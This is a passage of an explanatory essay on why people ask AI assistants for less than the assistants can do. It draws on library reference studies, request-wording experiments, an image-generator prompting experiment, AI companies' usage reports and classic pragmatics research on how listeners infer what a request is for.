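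The secretary would therefore ask for the formula even if they thought the merge had an even chance of working. A rise in their estimate from 50% to 60% would lead them to ask for the whole merge instead, even though a larger rise, from 10% to 40%, would not. The calculation leaves out the risk that a botched merge loses members' addresses, which would raise the threshold further. A user who asks for only one step may therefore think the assistant could probably do the whole task but not want to risk the files.

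### Asking for a familiar product

People also ask for a source they know exists because they assume it contains, or will lead to, what they need. A student in Cole's study asked for "reports of the Bureau of Standards" because they wanted to know how to measure the wool content of a mixed fabric. The librarian found the answer through *Chemical Abstracts*, a guide to published research in chemistry. The reports would have been the wrong place to look, but the librarian could not have known that from the request alone.

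Taylor distinguishes a question, which describes what someone is unsure about, from a command, which asks for a particular item. A command works well if the person knows both what they want and how the library is organised. Taylor thinks people may well know the first but seldom know the second. When they name an item, they do the part of the job that the librarian does better.

Halldorsson and Murfin tested how easily library staff noticed this kind of request. They sent investigators to two university libraries to ask for a type of source without saying what they really needed. For example, an investigator who wanted material on how lifestyles relate to architecture asked for an index to philosophy. Professional librarians asked what the person was looking for in 9 of 10 cases, but staff without a library degree did so in only 5 of 10. Both groups did better when the investigator asked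 for books on a whole subject, such as literature. Halldorsson and Murfin think the real need is harder to spot behind a request for a type of source because the request looks like a sensible way to find something. The investigators acted confused and said they were new, so staff might miss more of these requests from people who seem confident.

A tenant who wants to complain about a broken boiler might ask an assistant for a template letter, because templates are what search engines find. The assistant could draft the actual letter from the tenant's emails with the landlord, and the tenant would then have no use for a template. The formula the secretary asked for was a step in the secretary's task, whereas a template is a general product for people who have no one to write the letter for them.

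### Wording a request around a doubt

People who are unsure whether someone can help may still ask for everything they want, but phrase the request to allow for a refusal. Francik and Clark (1985), in *How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance*, proposed that speakers design a request around the greatest obstacle they expect. Someone who suspects a friend has not seen a concert's starting time can ask, "Did you happen to see what time the concert begins?" This amounts to "If you saw it, tell me", so the friend can say no without awkwardness.

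Linglib's *Phenomena.Politeness.Studies.FrancikClark1985*, which restates the results of Francik and Clark's 1985 paper as computer code, gives the main figures for the paper's three experiments. In the first, 30 people each produced requests for 24 situations. Twelve involved doubt about whether the other person was able to answer, eight involved doubt about their willingness, and four involved the speaker's own memory. Each situation had one version with a large obstacle and one with a small obstacle. For example, the speaker had to ask the time of a student who either was wearing a watch or clearly was not. People made fewer direct requests when the obstacle was large, and they matched their wording to it, using phrases such as "Do you know?" when they doubted the other person's knowledge.

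In the second experiment, ten people ranked these requests by directness, with 1 as the most direct. Requests that faced a large obstacle had an average rank of 4.09, compared with 3.64 for those that faced a small one. In the third, 18 people used a seven-point scale to rate the appropriateness of five ways of making a request. They gave "Do you know?" an average of 5.19 when ability was in doubt and 2.63 when willingness was. "Can you?" and "Could you?" scored well in every kind of situation, though less well when the obstacle was large.

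Most of these changes affected how people asked but not what they asked for. The exception was sidestepping, Francik and Clark's term for asking for something related that the other person will be more willing to give. When willingness was in doubt, people sidestepped in 23% of requests with a large obstacle and 9% of those with a small one. When permission was involved, the figures were 37% and 17%. People never sidestepped when ability was in doubt.

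The experiments therefore support the idea that speakers plan around obstacles, but they do not show people asking for less because they doubt someone's ability. They could hardly have shown people giving up, because the researchers supplied the goal and told everyone to make a request. It may also matter that a person facing a student without a watch only doubts that the student can help, while the secretary is sure that the assistant cannot edit files. A doubtful secretary could have asked, "Can you open these two lists and merge them?", and the assistant would have learned both what they wanted and what they were unsure about.

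### Talking like a computer

A low opinion of an assistant can also affect how people word a request. Some of Hoefer's participants gave TellTime clipped statements, such as "9 am ate breakfast", while others chatted about their day as they would to a friend. One of the cautious participants had used Zoom's automatic transcripts and assumed they "needed to speak like a computer" for the calendar to understand. The participant who entered one event at a time said they would have told a person about their day in whatever order things came to mind. They also felt rushed, because they had learned from using Siri that an assistant interrupts after a few seconds of silence.

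The computer science students were the most cautious, and people with less experience of technology were more willing to experiment. Luger and Sellen had found almost the opposite among users of early voice assistants, where people who understood speech recognition kept trying other wordings after a failure. Knowing that speech recognition is difficult may help someone persist with a poor system but make them less willing to experiment with a good one. Both groups were small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

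Some participants began to speak more naturally once they saw what TellTime could do. A few tested it with requests they did not need, such as moving every event by an hour, but most did not. Hoefer cites research by Kate Moran that found Siri and Alexa users were similarly reluctant to explore, even after those assistants had improved.

When users believe an assistant needs simple input, they may leave out remarks that could reveal a larger goal. A person telling a friend about their day might mention that they are tracking their hours because they never have time to exercise, and the friend could then suggest where to fit exercise in. An entry like "9 am ate breakfast" doesn't reveal that goal. Ten such entries produce the same calendar as one long story, though dictating them may take more effort, so the assistant can complete the task correctly without learning what the user wanted the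 calendar for.

Hoefer inferred these beliefs from what people said during and after the test, but did not give people different expectations to see whether their language changed. Some of the short entries may reflect how those people like to use a calendar.

### Asking more of a better model

Researchers can't easily tell how much a user has left out of a request without knowing what the user wants. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by setting the goal for participants. They showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an AI image generator. They assigned pictures and generators at random, so the groups using different generators had the same goals on average.

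The experiment ran online in December 2023, and the analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Participants had up to 25 minutes and had to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the closest fifth. The generator treated every prompt separately and kept no memory of earlier attempts, and the participants knew this. They did not know which of three systems they were using:

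- DALL-E 2, an older image model from OpenAI, used each prompt as written.
- DALL-E 3, its more capable successor, also received prompts mostly as written. By default, another OpenAI model, GPT-4, rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3, so the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave them alone. This greatly reduced the rewriting but did not stop it entirely.
- DALL-E 3 with rewriting let GPT-4 revise each prompt without telling the participant.

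The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and measuring how similar each was to the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers and gives similar images similar lists. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2. This is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal.

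People using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words described more of the picture. The people using DALL-E 3 were also more likely to build on their previous prompt instead of starting again.

#### Why a better model need not lead to longer prompts

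Jahani and colleagues use a simple model to explain why people might put more effort into prompts for a better generator. If $\theta$ is the generator's capacity, $s$ is the person's skill and $x$ is the effort they put into a prompt, the quality of the result is

$$Q(\theta, s, x) = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}.$$

Each unit of effort costs the person $k$, so they choose $x$ to maximise $Q - kx$. When $\theta s$ is greater than $k$, the best choice is

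$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right).$$

The paper's conclusion that effort rises with the generator's capacity follows from this formula only while $\theta s / k$ is below $e$, or about 2.72. Above that point, a better generator produces such good results from a short prompt that a longer one isn't worth writing. In theory, then, people could put either more or less effort into requests to a better system, but in the experiment they wrote more.

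#### Running the same prompts on both models

DALL-E 3 could have done better because it was a better model or because people wrote better prompts for it. To separate the two, the researchers later ran prompts from the DALL-E 2 and unrewritten DALL-E 3 groups on both models. Leaving out $s$, which does not change, the total gain in quality is

$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{Q(\theta_2, x_1^*) - Q(\theta_1, x_1^*)}_{\text{better model, same prompts}} + \underbrace{Q(\theta_2, x_2^*) - Q(\theta_2, x_1^*)}_{\text{same model, changed prompts}}.$$

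Here $\theta_1$ is DALL-E 2 and $x_1^*$ is the effort people put into prompts for it. Likewise, $\theta_2$ is DALL-E 3 and $x_2^*$ is the effort people put into prompts for that model.

| Model people wrote the prompts for | Model that made the images | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not statistically significant) |
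| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain, and changed prompts for the other 49%. The evidence for the effect of changed prompts is weaker (p = 0.024), so the split is approximate. People at all levels of performance seemed to benefit from changing their prompts, with no clear difference between stronger and weaker participants.

The people who wrote shorter prompts for DALL-E 2 were not making a mistake, since the longer prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2. Their habits would become a problem only if DALL-E 3 replaced DALL-E 2 and they kept prompting the same way, in which case they would get about half of the possible improvement. That figure is an estimate, because the researchers tested each model's prompts on the other model but did not switch people between models. Someone used to DALL-E 2 might adjust quickly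 after seeing better images, or might keep their old habits.

Participants didn't know which model they had, so the experiment shows that people adjust their requests to the ability they experience. It does not show what would happen if someone only told them a model was better. Participants also used the longer prompts to describe the same picture in more detail, whereas the secretary would have to ask for a different and larger task.

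#### Letting another model fill in the prompt

If people ask for too little, an assistant could try to improve their requests. GPT-4 rewrote prompts for this purpose, usually by adding detail. But people whose prompts it rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher than people using DALL-E 2, so rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

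GPT-4 could not see the target picture, and it rewrote prompts to make images generally better. A participant trying to copy a plain photograph of a building had no use for a more dramatic sky, though the same addition might please someone who typed "a nice building" with nothing particular in mind. The experiment is therefore evidence against filling in a request without knowing the goal or telling the user, but not against every kind of help with prompts. A system that asked about the target, or showed people its revised prompt, might have done better.

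Jahani and colleagues tested only one change of image model during a single short session, and they list text generation and programming among the areas that still need study. Their participants also had the unusual advantage of seeing the target picture beside their own attempts, so they could tell what was missing and whether a more detailed prompt brought them closer. The secretary has no such picture to compare the formula with.

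## What usage records show about abilities left unused

Jahani and colleagues set the goal for their participants, but the companies that run assistants seldom know what people were trying to achieve with the millions of requests in their records. If the club secretary and the clerk both ask for a formula that marks duplicate names, their requests look the same in the records, even if their goals differ.

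### The capability overhang

OpenAI has used its records to argue that most people use far less of ChatGPT than they could. In its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), "capability overhang" means the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, compares what AI can do with the value people get from it. These gaps are different because someone can use every feature and gain very little.

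To estimate how deeply people use ChatGPT, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. A model typically generates more of them for a harder question. OpenAI included only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who pay $20 a month and all have the same reasoning models and tools. It compared the median subscriber, its "typical user", with the one at the 95th percentile, its "power user".

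| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per person | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Power user against typical user | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times as many |
| Average OpenAI employee against typical user | 15 times as many | More than 5 times as many |

If the same people lead on both measures, power users also send about two and a half times as many messages. In that case, part of the sevenfold gap comes from using ChatGPT more often, and part from requests that take more reasoning.

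In *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), OpenAI also looked at people who had used ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, in the past month. Of these, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Among the 9,000 workers OpenAI surveyed for the report, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time.

### What the gaps can show

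The sevenfold figure compares users with one another, not with what ChatGPT can do, so it doesn't show that typical users underestimate ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in a footnote, where it calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

Reasoning tokens also depend heavily on the kind of task. In its June report on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) counted all the tokens in work conversations, including Claude's reasoning. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. That difference is about fifteenfold, twice the gap OpenAI reported between power users and typical users. Token use also doesn't reliably track the value of the work. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists'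 tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the top tenth of its enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical ones in June, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI re-ranks the companies by this measure each month, so the top tenth in June may not be the companies that led in January. Agents also produce far more text than chat because they carry out long tasks in many steps, so a company that starts using them can move up the ranking even if its staff have learned nothing new about what AI can do.

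The shares of people who have never used a feature better indicate what users know, but they have problems too. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the 19% who had never used data analysis may include people whose jobs involve no data to analyse. If the secretary and the clerk had Enterprise accounts but had never uploaded a spreadsheet, both would be in the 19%, although only the secretary wanted more than a formula. The 19% would also exclude someone who tried data analysis once, got a bad result and gave up.

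heise online also notes that heavier use would benefit OpenAI, which sells subscriptions and whose report ends by promoting partnerships with governments. That is a reason to check OpenAI's interpretation, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid saying that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a strong existing demand. He describes people who open ChatGPT at most about twice a week and "can't think of anything to do with it" on a typical day. He is mostly discussing the 90% or more of users who don't pay, whereas OpenAI's sevenfold gap is among those who do.

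Evans's description also fits more than one explanation. A person may be unable to think of a use for an assistant because they have no need for one or because they don't know which of their chores it could do, and usage records look the same in both cases.

### Reasons other than not knowing

Workplace rules stop some people from using abilities they know about. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. The main barriers they reported were employers' restrictions and a need for training. Even among those who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks.

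The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* describes a survey in which 64% of workers had used AI chatbots at work, rising to 83% where employers encouraged it. Encouragement may explain the difference, although employers probably encourage chatbot use most where the work suits it.

OpenAI's staff show how much people use AI when few of these barriers apply. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of OpenAI workers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for people with accounts through other organisations and 16.5% for those with personal accounts. Johnston and colleagues argue that such large differences between people with the same models must come from their circumstances, such as access to files, skills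 and managers' expectations. But OpenAI's workers also swap tips about what the models can do, so their beliefs about the models are probably more accurate too.

People may also choose a weaker tool because it is good enough. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that paying users who could pick any Claude model used Opus, the most capable class, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that a cheaper model may already handle most educational tasks well, or that students may be saving their usage allowance.

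The setting also affects what people ask for. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the main topic on phones at every hour of the day. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete or create something at work as outside it. Someone who uses their phone to ask about a rash may still know that the assistant can build a spreadsheet.

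Some people also want to keep part of the work for themselves. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users about what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like, over half described working with AI on things that felt meaningful or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. A person with both hopes might give AI an expenses form but write a speech themselves, regardless of how well they think AI could write it.

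### Whether people ask for more as they gain experience

If low expectations hold people back, their requests should become more ambitious as they see what an assistant can do. Anthropic's March report seems consistent with this. It used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their prompts took more years of education to understand. They were prominent among people revising manuscripts and raising money for startups, while newer users were prominent among those writing haikus and checking sports scores.

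The longer-standing users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task and about 4 after further adjustments for model, country and type of use. These users brought harder tasks and had more back-and-forth with Claude, and they were less likely to delegate a task to it entirely.

Anthropic compared different people rather than following the same people over time. It acknowledges in its report that early users may have been more technical from the start, and that those who found Claude unhelpful may have left.

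Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, avoided much of this problem by following individuals. They selected 11,905 people who had not used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in the first three months of 2024 and so were probably new to it. They examined all these people's conversations from April to September and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last.

Overall use of Bing Copilot changed a good deal in those six months. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the change came from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from earlier users, rather than from people learning to ask for more. Individuals barely changed. Their sentences grew 6–10% longer, the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most, and the number of different kinds of task each person brought fell by roughly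 10–30%.

The heaviest users also wrote longer sentences and brought more complex tasks from their earliest conversations, so I doubt that experience explains most of the differences in Anthropic's comparison. Zhu and colleagues had already found, in a public collection of chats called WildChat, that people settle early into ways of phrasing requests. Hicke and Tomlinson show that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones, so it matters that Hicke and Tomlinson also found similar habits among ordinary users.

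The categories in these records are broad, though. A two-line email and a forty-page report both count as writing text, so a person could move from one to the other without appearing to change. Averages can also miss changes if people changed in opposite directions. And the records date from 2024, before most people could give an assistant a task lasting hours.

Other long-running records show more change. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, grouped people by when they signed up and found that each group became more active over time. OpenAI credits better models and the discovery of new uses, but the rise alone doesn't show how much each contributed. HRD's *What employees really use AI for at work* reports that work fell from 47% of messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later, mainly because existing groups of users changed what they asked for.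 In Anthropic's comparison, by contrast, longer-standing users used the assistant more for work. The products differ, but following groups over time can give different results from comparing old and new users on one date.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated, dating back to December 2022. Participants' topics became more diverse over time, the opposite of the narrowing in Bing Copilot. However, people who donate their conversations may be unusual, and a new topic isn't necessarily a larger task.

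#### Larger tasks in 2026

Johnston and colleagues have the clearest evidence that people now ask for larger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of personal-account Codex users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of skilled human work rose nearly tenfold. An automated classifier estimated the hours. The number of weekly Codex users also grew more than fivefold, so at least four in five of June's users were not using it at the start of January. The newcomers were less likely to be software developers and would not obviously bring larger tasks, so established users may account for some of the rise. Codex and its models also improved in those months, which could have led people to ask for more even if their understanding of what AI can do had not changed.

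Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, followed a fixed set of companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025. The companies' output tokens rose nearly fourfold by March 2026, which could mean larger requests, longer answers or more employees using ChatGPT. Growth sped up in early 2026 at companies that had started at different times, which suggests a change that reached all of them at once, such as a better product. If experience alone were responsible, growth should have sped up earlier at companies that started earlier.

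In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found that requests for information fell by 5% as a share of all requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat between June and September 2025. They drew a fresh sample each week, so they could not tell whether individuals had changed. They also found that almost half of consultants' work activities were missing from consultants' chats, and they regard such gaps as room for growth. But their data excluded Copilot's features inside other programs, so they would have missed a consultant's use of it to summarise emails in Outlook.

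### Asking users what they believe

None of these records contain users' beliefs, but Anthropic's June report links usage to survey answers about what AI can do. About 9,700 people estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and Anthropic examined up to 20 recent sessions from each. Those who more often handed Claude whole tasks also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic says people may learn what AI can do by delegating to it, or may delegate because they already think it capable.

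The respondents generally thought AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had seen people in the same occupations do with Claude. This is evidence against the idea that people leave abilities unused mainly because they don't know about them. But Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, who are the most likely to underestimate Claude, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics.

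*Tailored to you* (2026) followed the same people over several sessions with a chatbot. Participants rated it as more competent each time. They also told it more about themselves, but the study could not show whether one change caused the other.

### Changing beliefs and watching requests

To find out whether beliefs limit requests, researchers would need to change some people's beliefs and leave others' alone. They could first ask users what they think an assistant can do, then tell a random half about abilities they have missed, and compare what both halves ask for over the following weeks. If $B$ is the share of each half who believe the assistant can do a task, and $R$ is the share who go on to ask for it, the effect of belief is

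$$\frac{R_{\text{informed}} - R_{\text{uninformed}}}{B_{\text{informed}} - B_{\text{uninformed}}}.$$

Suppose the information raises the share of users who believe the assistant can merge files from 40% to 60%, and the share who ask for a merge from 10% to 14%. Dividing the 4-point rise in requests by the 20-point rise in belief gives $4/20$, so one in five of the people whose belief changed went on to ask, and the other four in five had some other reason not to.

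This calculation assumes that the information affects requests only by changing beliefs, but a demonstration of merging two lists would also remind people that their own lists need merging. The uninformed half should therefore see the same task without being told that the assistant can do it.

The researchers should also record actual requests instead of asking people what they plan to do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, almost nobody said they would use AI to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% of those given the question did.

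In an experiment close to this design, Humlum and Vestergaard showed randomly chosen workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on tasks in their own jobs. According to a summary published by Chicago Booth, a business school, the workers' estimates of the savings rose, but a follow-up survey found that they were no more likely to start using ChatGPT. The experiment did not lift any employer's restrictions or provide training, so it cannot show that restrictions or a lack of training held people back. It also measured only whether people used ChatGPT at all, so existing users could have begun asking for larger tasks without affecting the result.

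Other experiments have changed people's tools rather than their beliefs. Jahani and colleagues gave people a better model without telling them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that workers given access to Copilot in a field experiment cut the 11.5 hours a week they had spent on email by about a quarter, but spent as long in meetings as before and wrote roughly as many documents.

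Information had a much larger effect in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Kim, Kim and Koning (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) showed some of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with the largest revenue gains among the most successful. The experiment compared companies, not individual people's requests.

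This result may differ from the Danish one because people learned different things. A worker who sees an estimate that ChatGPT would halve the time for a task learns that it is useful, but one who sees an example from another company also learns what to ask for. Being told "It can merge two spreadsheets" would probably help the secretary more than a figure for hours saved. The startups also had more freedom to act on what they learned, whereas an employee whose company blocks ChatGPT cannot use it for work, however capable they think it is.

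## How listeners work out what a request is for

Usage records preserve the words of a request, but a listener can often tell what the request is for. A dinner guest who hears "Can you reach the salt?" passes the salt, although the question is literally only about the guest's reach. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists developed detailed accounts of how listeners do this. All of them depend on what speakers and listeners believe about each other.

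### Grice's cooperative principle

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice observed that most conversations are joint efforts with some accepted purpose. He proposed that people expect one another to follow a "cooperative principle" by contributing what that purpose requires at each point. It implies, more specifically, that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear.

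Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. This reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver can conclude it is probably open and selling petrol. The passer-by has made an inference too, since the driver never asked for anything.

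Grice thought similar expectations apply to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who is still mixing ingredients doesn't expect to be handed an oven cloth, even though it will be useful later. Grice was less sure that giving too much information breaks a rule, because it may only waste time. But the extra information can also raise side issues or make the listener look for a point that isn't there.

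Grice's cooperative principle requires a speaker and listener to share only an immediate aim. Two people can cooperate in mending a car, for example, even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other behind. Davies (2000) warns that people tend to confuse Grice's technical term with cooperation in the everyday sense. The principle helps explain how a listener understands a request, but it doesn't imply that the listener should serve the speaker's larger goals.

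### Asking by asking about ability

"Can you reach the salt?" is an indirect request, which means a request made by saying something else. The philosopher John Searle explained in 1975 how such requests work, using four conditions that an ordinary request has to meet:

- The listener is able to do the act (the preparatory condition).
- The speaker wants the listener to do it (the sincerity condition).
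- The speaker refers to a future act by the listener (the propositional content condition).
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the listener to do it (the essential condition).

A speaker can make a request indirectly by raising one of these conditions. "Can you reach the salt?" asks about the listener's ability, and "I want the salt" states the speaker's wish. At a dinner table, the speaker can usually see that the listener is able to reach the salt, so the listener looks for another reason for the question and concludes that the speaker is asking for the salt.

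Beliefs about the assistant's abilities bear on the preparatory condition. Someone who doubts the assistant's ability can word the request to address that doubt, as Francik and Clark's participants did. A user might ask, for example, "Can you merge two spreadsheets?" But someone with no spreadsheets to merge could ask the same question just to find out what the assistant can do.

### Clark's calls to merchants

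People who hear "Could you close the door?" usually close it without answering "Yes" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). The psychologist Herbert Clark wanted to know when people also answer the literal question. For the experiments in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), a friendly-sounding young woman telephoned 950 businesses in the San Francisco area, made one request of each, and wrote down the reply. She also asked some restaurants a follow-up question.

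Clark proposed that speakers sometimes mean the literal question in a request seriously and sometimes only as a formality. Suppose someone has been reading out square roots from a table, and a colleague says, "Now can you tell me the square root of 10?" The colleague already knows the person can, so "It's 3.16" is enough. If the person is reading a newspaper in an armchair, the colleague may doubt that they can, and "Yes, it's 3.16" is a more natural reply.

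The merchants' replies varied a great deal with the wording:

| Who took the call | Request | Answered only the literal question | Answered it and gave the information | Gave only the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops | "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Small shops | "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Liquor stores | "Could you tell me the price" of a bottle of whiskey | 0% | 15% | 77% |
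| Liquor stores | Does a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| Banks | "Can you tell me" the savings rate | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Banks | "Are you able to tell me" the savings rate | 4% | 30% | 64% |

The remaining merchants misunderstood, refused or gave some other kind of reply.

Clark used the replies to estimate two probabilities. The first, $q$, is the probability that a merchant takes the literal question seriously, and the second, $r$, is the probability that the merchant thinks the caller is also making the indirect request. In Clark's preferred model, a merchant first answers the literal question with probability $q$. Merchants who have answered it go on to give the information with probability $r$. Those who have not answered it always give the information, because they have to say something. If $a$ is the share who answered only the literal question and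 $b$ is the share who did both, then

$$q = a + b, \qquad r = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

For "Do you close before seven tonight?", this gives $q = 0.72$ and $r = 0.81$, excluding unclassified replies. The estimate of $r$ depends on the assumed order of the decisions. For the question about whether Jim Beam costs more than $5 or $6, $r$ is 0.58 in this model but 0.78 if merchants decide about the request first. The shares in the table don't depend on that order.

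#### The cues merchants used

Clark identified six sources of information that listeners use, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others:

1. Some ways of making a request are customary. Merchants seldom answered the literal part of "Could you tell me…?", but often answered "Do you close before seven?" The customary requests were also clearer, so Clark could not isolate the effect of custom.
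2. Idiomatic wording suggests a formality. Bank staff answered the literal question 16% of the time after "Can you tell me…?" and 35% after the more unusual "Are you able to tell me…?"
3. Adding "please" marks a request. It lowered the 16% to 8%, but that difference was not statistically significant.
4. The words may spell out the request or leave part of it unstated. Liquor merchants answered "Do you have a price for…?" literally 44% of the time, compared with 16% for "Could you tell me the price…?"
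5. The answer to the literal question may be obvious. Shopkeepers know their closing time but may have to look up a price, and liquor merchants answered the literal question slightly more often when the caller wanted a price. This evidence was also weak.
6. The listener may know what the speaker is trying to do. When the caller began with "I've got $5 to spend", 67% of merchants answered whether Jim Beam cost more than $5. When she began with "I want to buy some bourbon", 50% did.

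Merchants did not always attend closely to the literal words. Of the seven who answered the literal part of "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?", six said yes or something like it, which literally meant that they did mind, and then gave the time.

#### Working back to the caller's plan

Clark's last experiment was about credit cards, which came in five main kinds in Palo Alto at the time. A caller with only a Master Charge card would naturally ask a restaurant whether it took Master Charge, while a caller with all five could ask whether it took credit cards. Clark reasoned that restaurant staff would infer from the question which cards the caller probably had, and from that what else she needed to know.

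The replies fit this account. When the caller asked about a particular card that the restaurant accepted, only 2 of 52 restaurants also listed the other cards they took, though all of them took others. When she asked whether they accepted "credit cards", 54% of the restaurants that accepted them told her which ones. When she asked about "any kinds of credit cards", which suggests that the kind matters, 89% did.

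Some staff also considered the caller's next goal, which was to pay without cash. Staff at 38% of the 16 restaurants that took no credit cards at all mentioned personal cheques. The figure is rough because the sample is so small, but none of the 186 replies from restaurants that could say yes mentioned cheques.

Clark concluded that listeners reconstruct as much of the caller's plan as they can, but know that the caller expects them to deal with only the first step or two. This is plausible, though Clark inferred what merchants thought from very short replies. Manners also affected how people replied. When students asked each other the time face to face, about half of those asked said "yes" before giving it, a much larger share than among merchants on the telephone.

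### Answers that serve a higher goal

Hobbs and Robinson (1978), in *Why Ask?*, studied conversations between an expert and an apprentice who were repairing an appliance. They concluded that an appropriate answer gives the questioner some information that helps them achieve the goals they had in asking. That allows many replies that don't directly answer the question. In the version published a year later, Hobbs and Robinson (1979) distinguish three kinds of indirect answer, and Clark's merchants gave examples of each:

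- The reply can answer the question indirectly. A merchant asked whether a bottle costs more than $5 can say that it costs $5.59.
- It can deny something the question takes for granted. One liquor dealer told the caller that the store had no Jim Beam in that size.
- It can serve a higher goal. A restaurant that takes no credit cards can say that it accepts local cheques.

A listener needs to know about the task to choose between these replies. An expert who knows how an appliance fits together can tell why an apprentice asks the size of a bolt, while a stranger could only give the size.

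### Reconstructing a plan step by step

Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a computer could follow. It is an early example of plan recognition, which means inferring the plan that a person's words or actions belong to. Their program played the part of a clerk at a railway station's information booth. When a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", it reasons as follows:

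1. The traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who ask whether something is true often want it to be true, so the traveller probably wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell anyone, so the traveller probably wants the clerk to tell them.
4. Telling someone the time results in their knowing it, so the traveller wants to know when the train leaves.

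The program then looks for obstacles, which are goals in the plan that the traveller cannot easily achieve without help. The traveller does not know whether the clerk can help or what the departure time is. The answer "Yes, at 3:15" provides both pieces of information.

None of these steps is certain. A parent leaving a child at the station might ask the child the same question and want only a yes, to confirm that the child knows when to board. At the second step, the speaker could be hoping that the answer is no. The program therefore rates competing interpretations, and rates an interpretation lower if it has a person trying to bring about something they believe is already true.

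Searching for obstacles also explains why a clerk might mention the platform to a traveller who asked only for the time. A traveller who doesn't know the platform could miss the train even with the correct time, so a helpful clerk might say, "3:15, from platform 7." A commuter who takes the same train every day has no such obstacle and doesn't need the extra detail.

Allen and Perrault separate information that the speaker meant to request from information that the listener adds to be helpful. In the answer "Yes, at 3:15", the time could be either. When the clerk doesn't know the time, "No" is a complete answer if the traveller meant only the literal question, but the clerk should give some explanation if the traveller was asking for the time.

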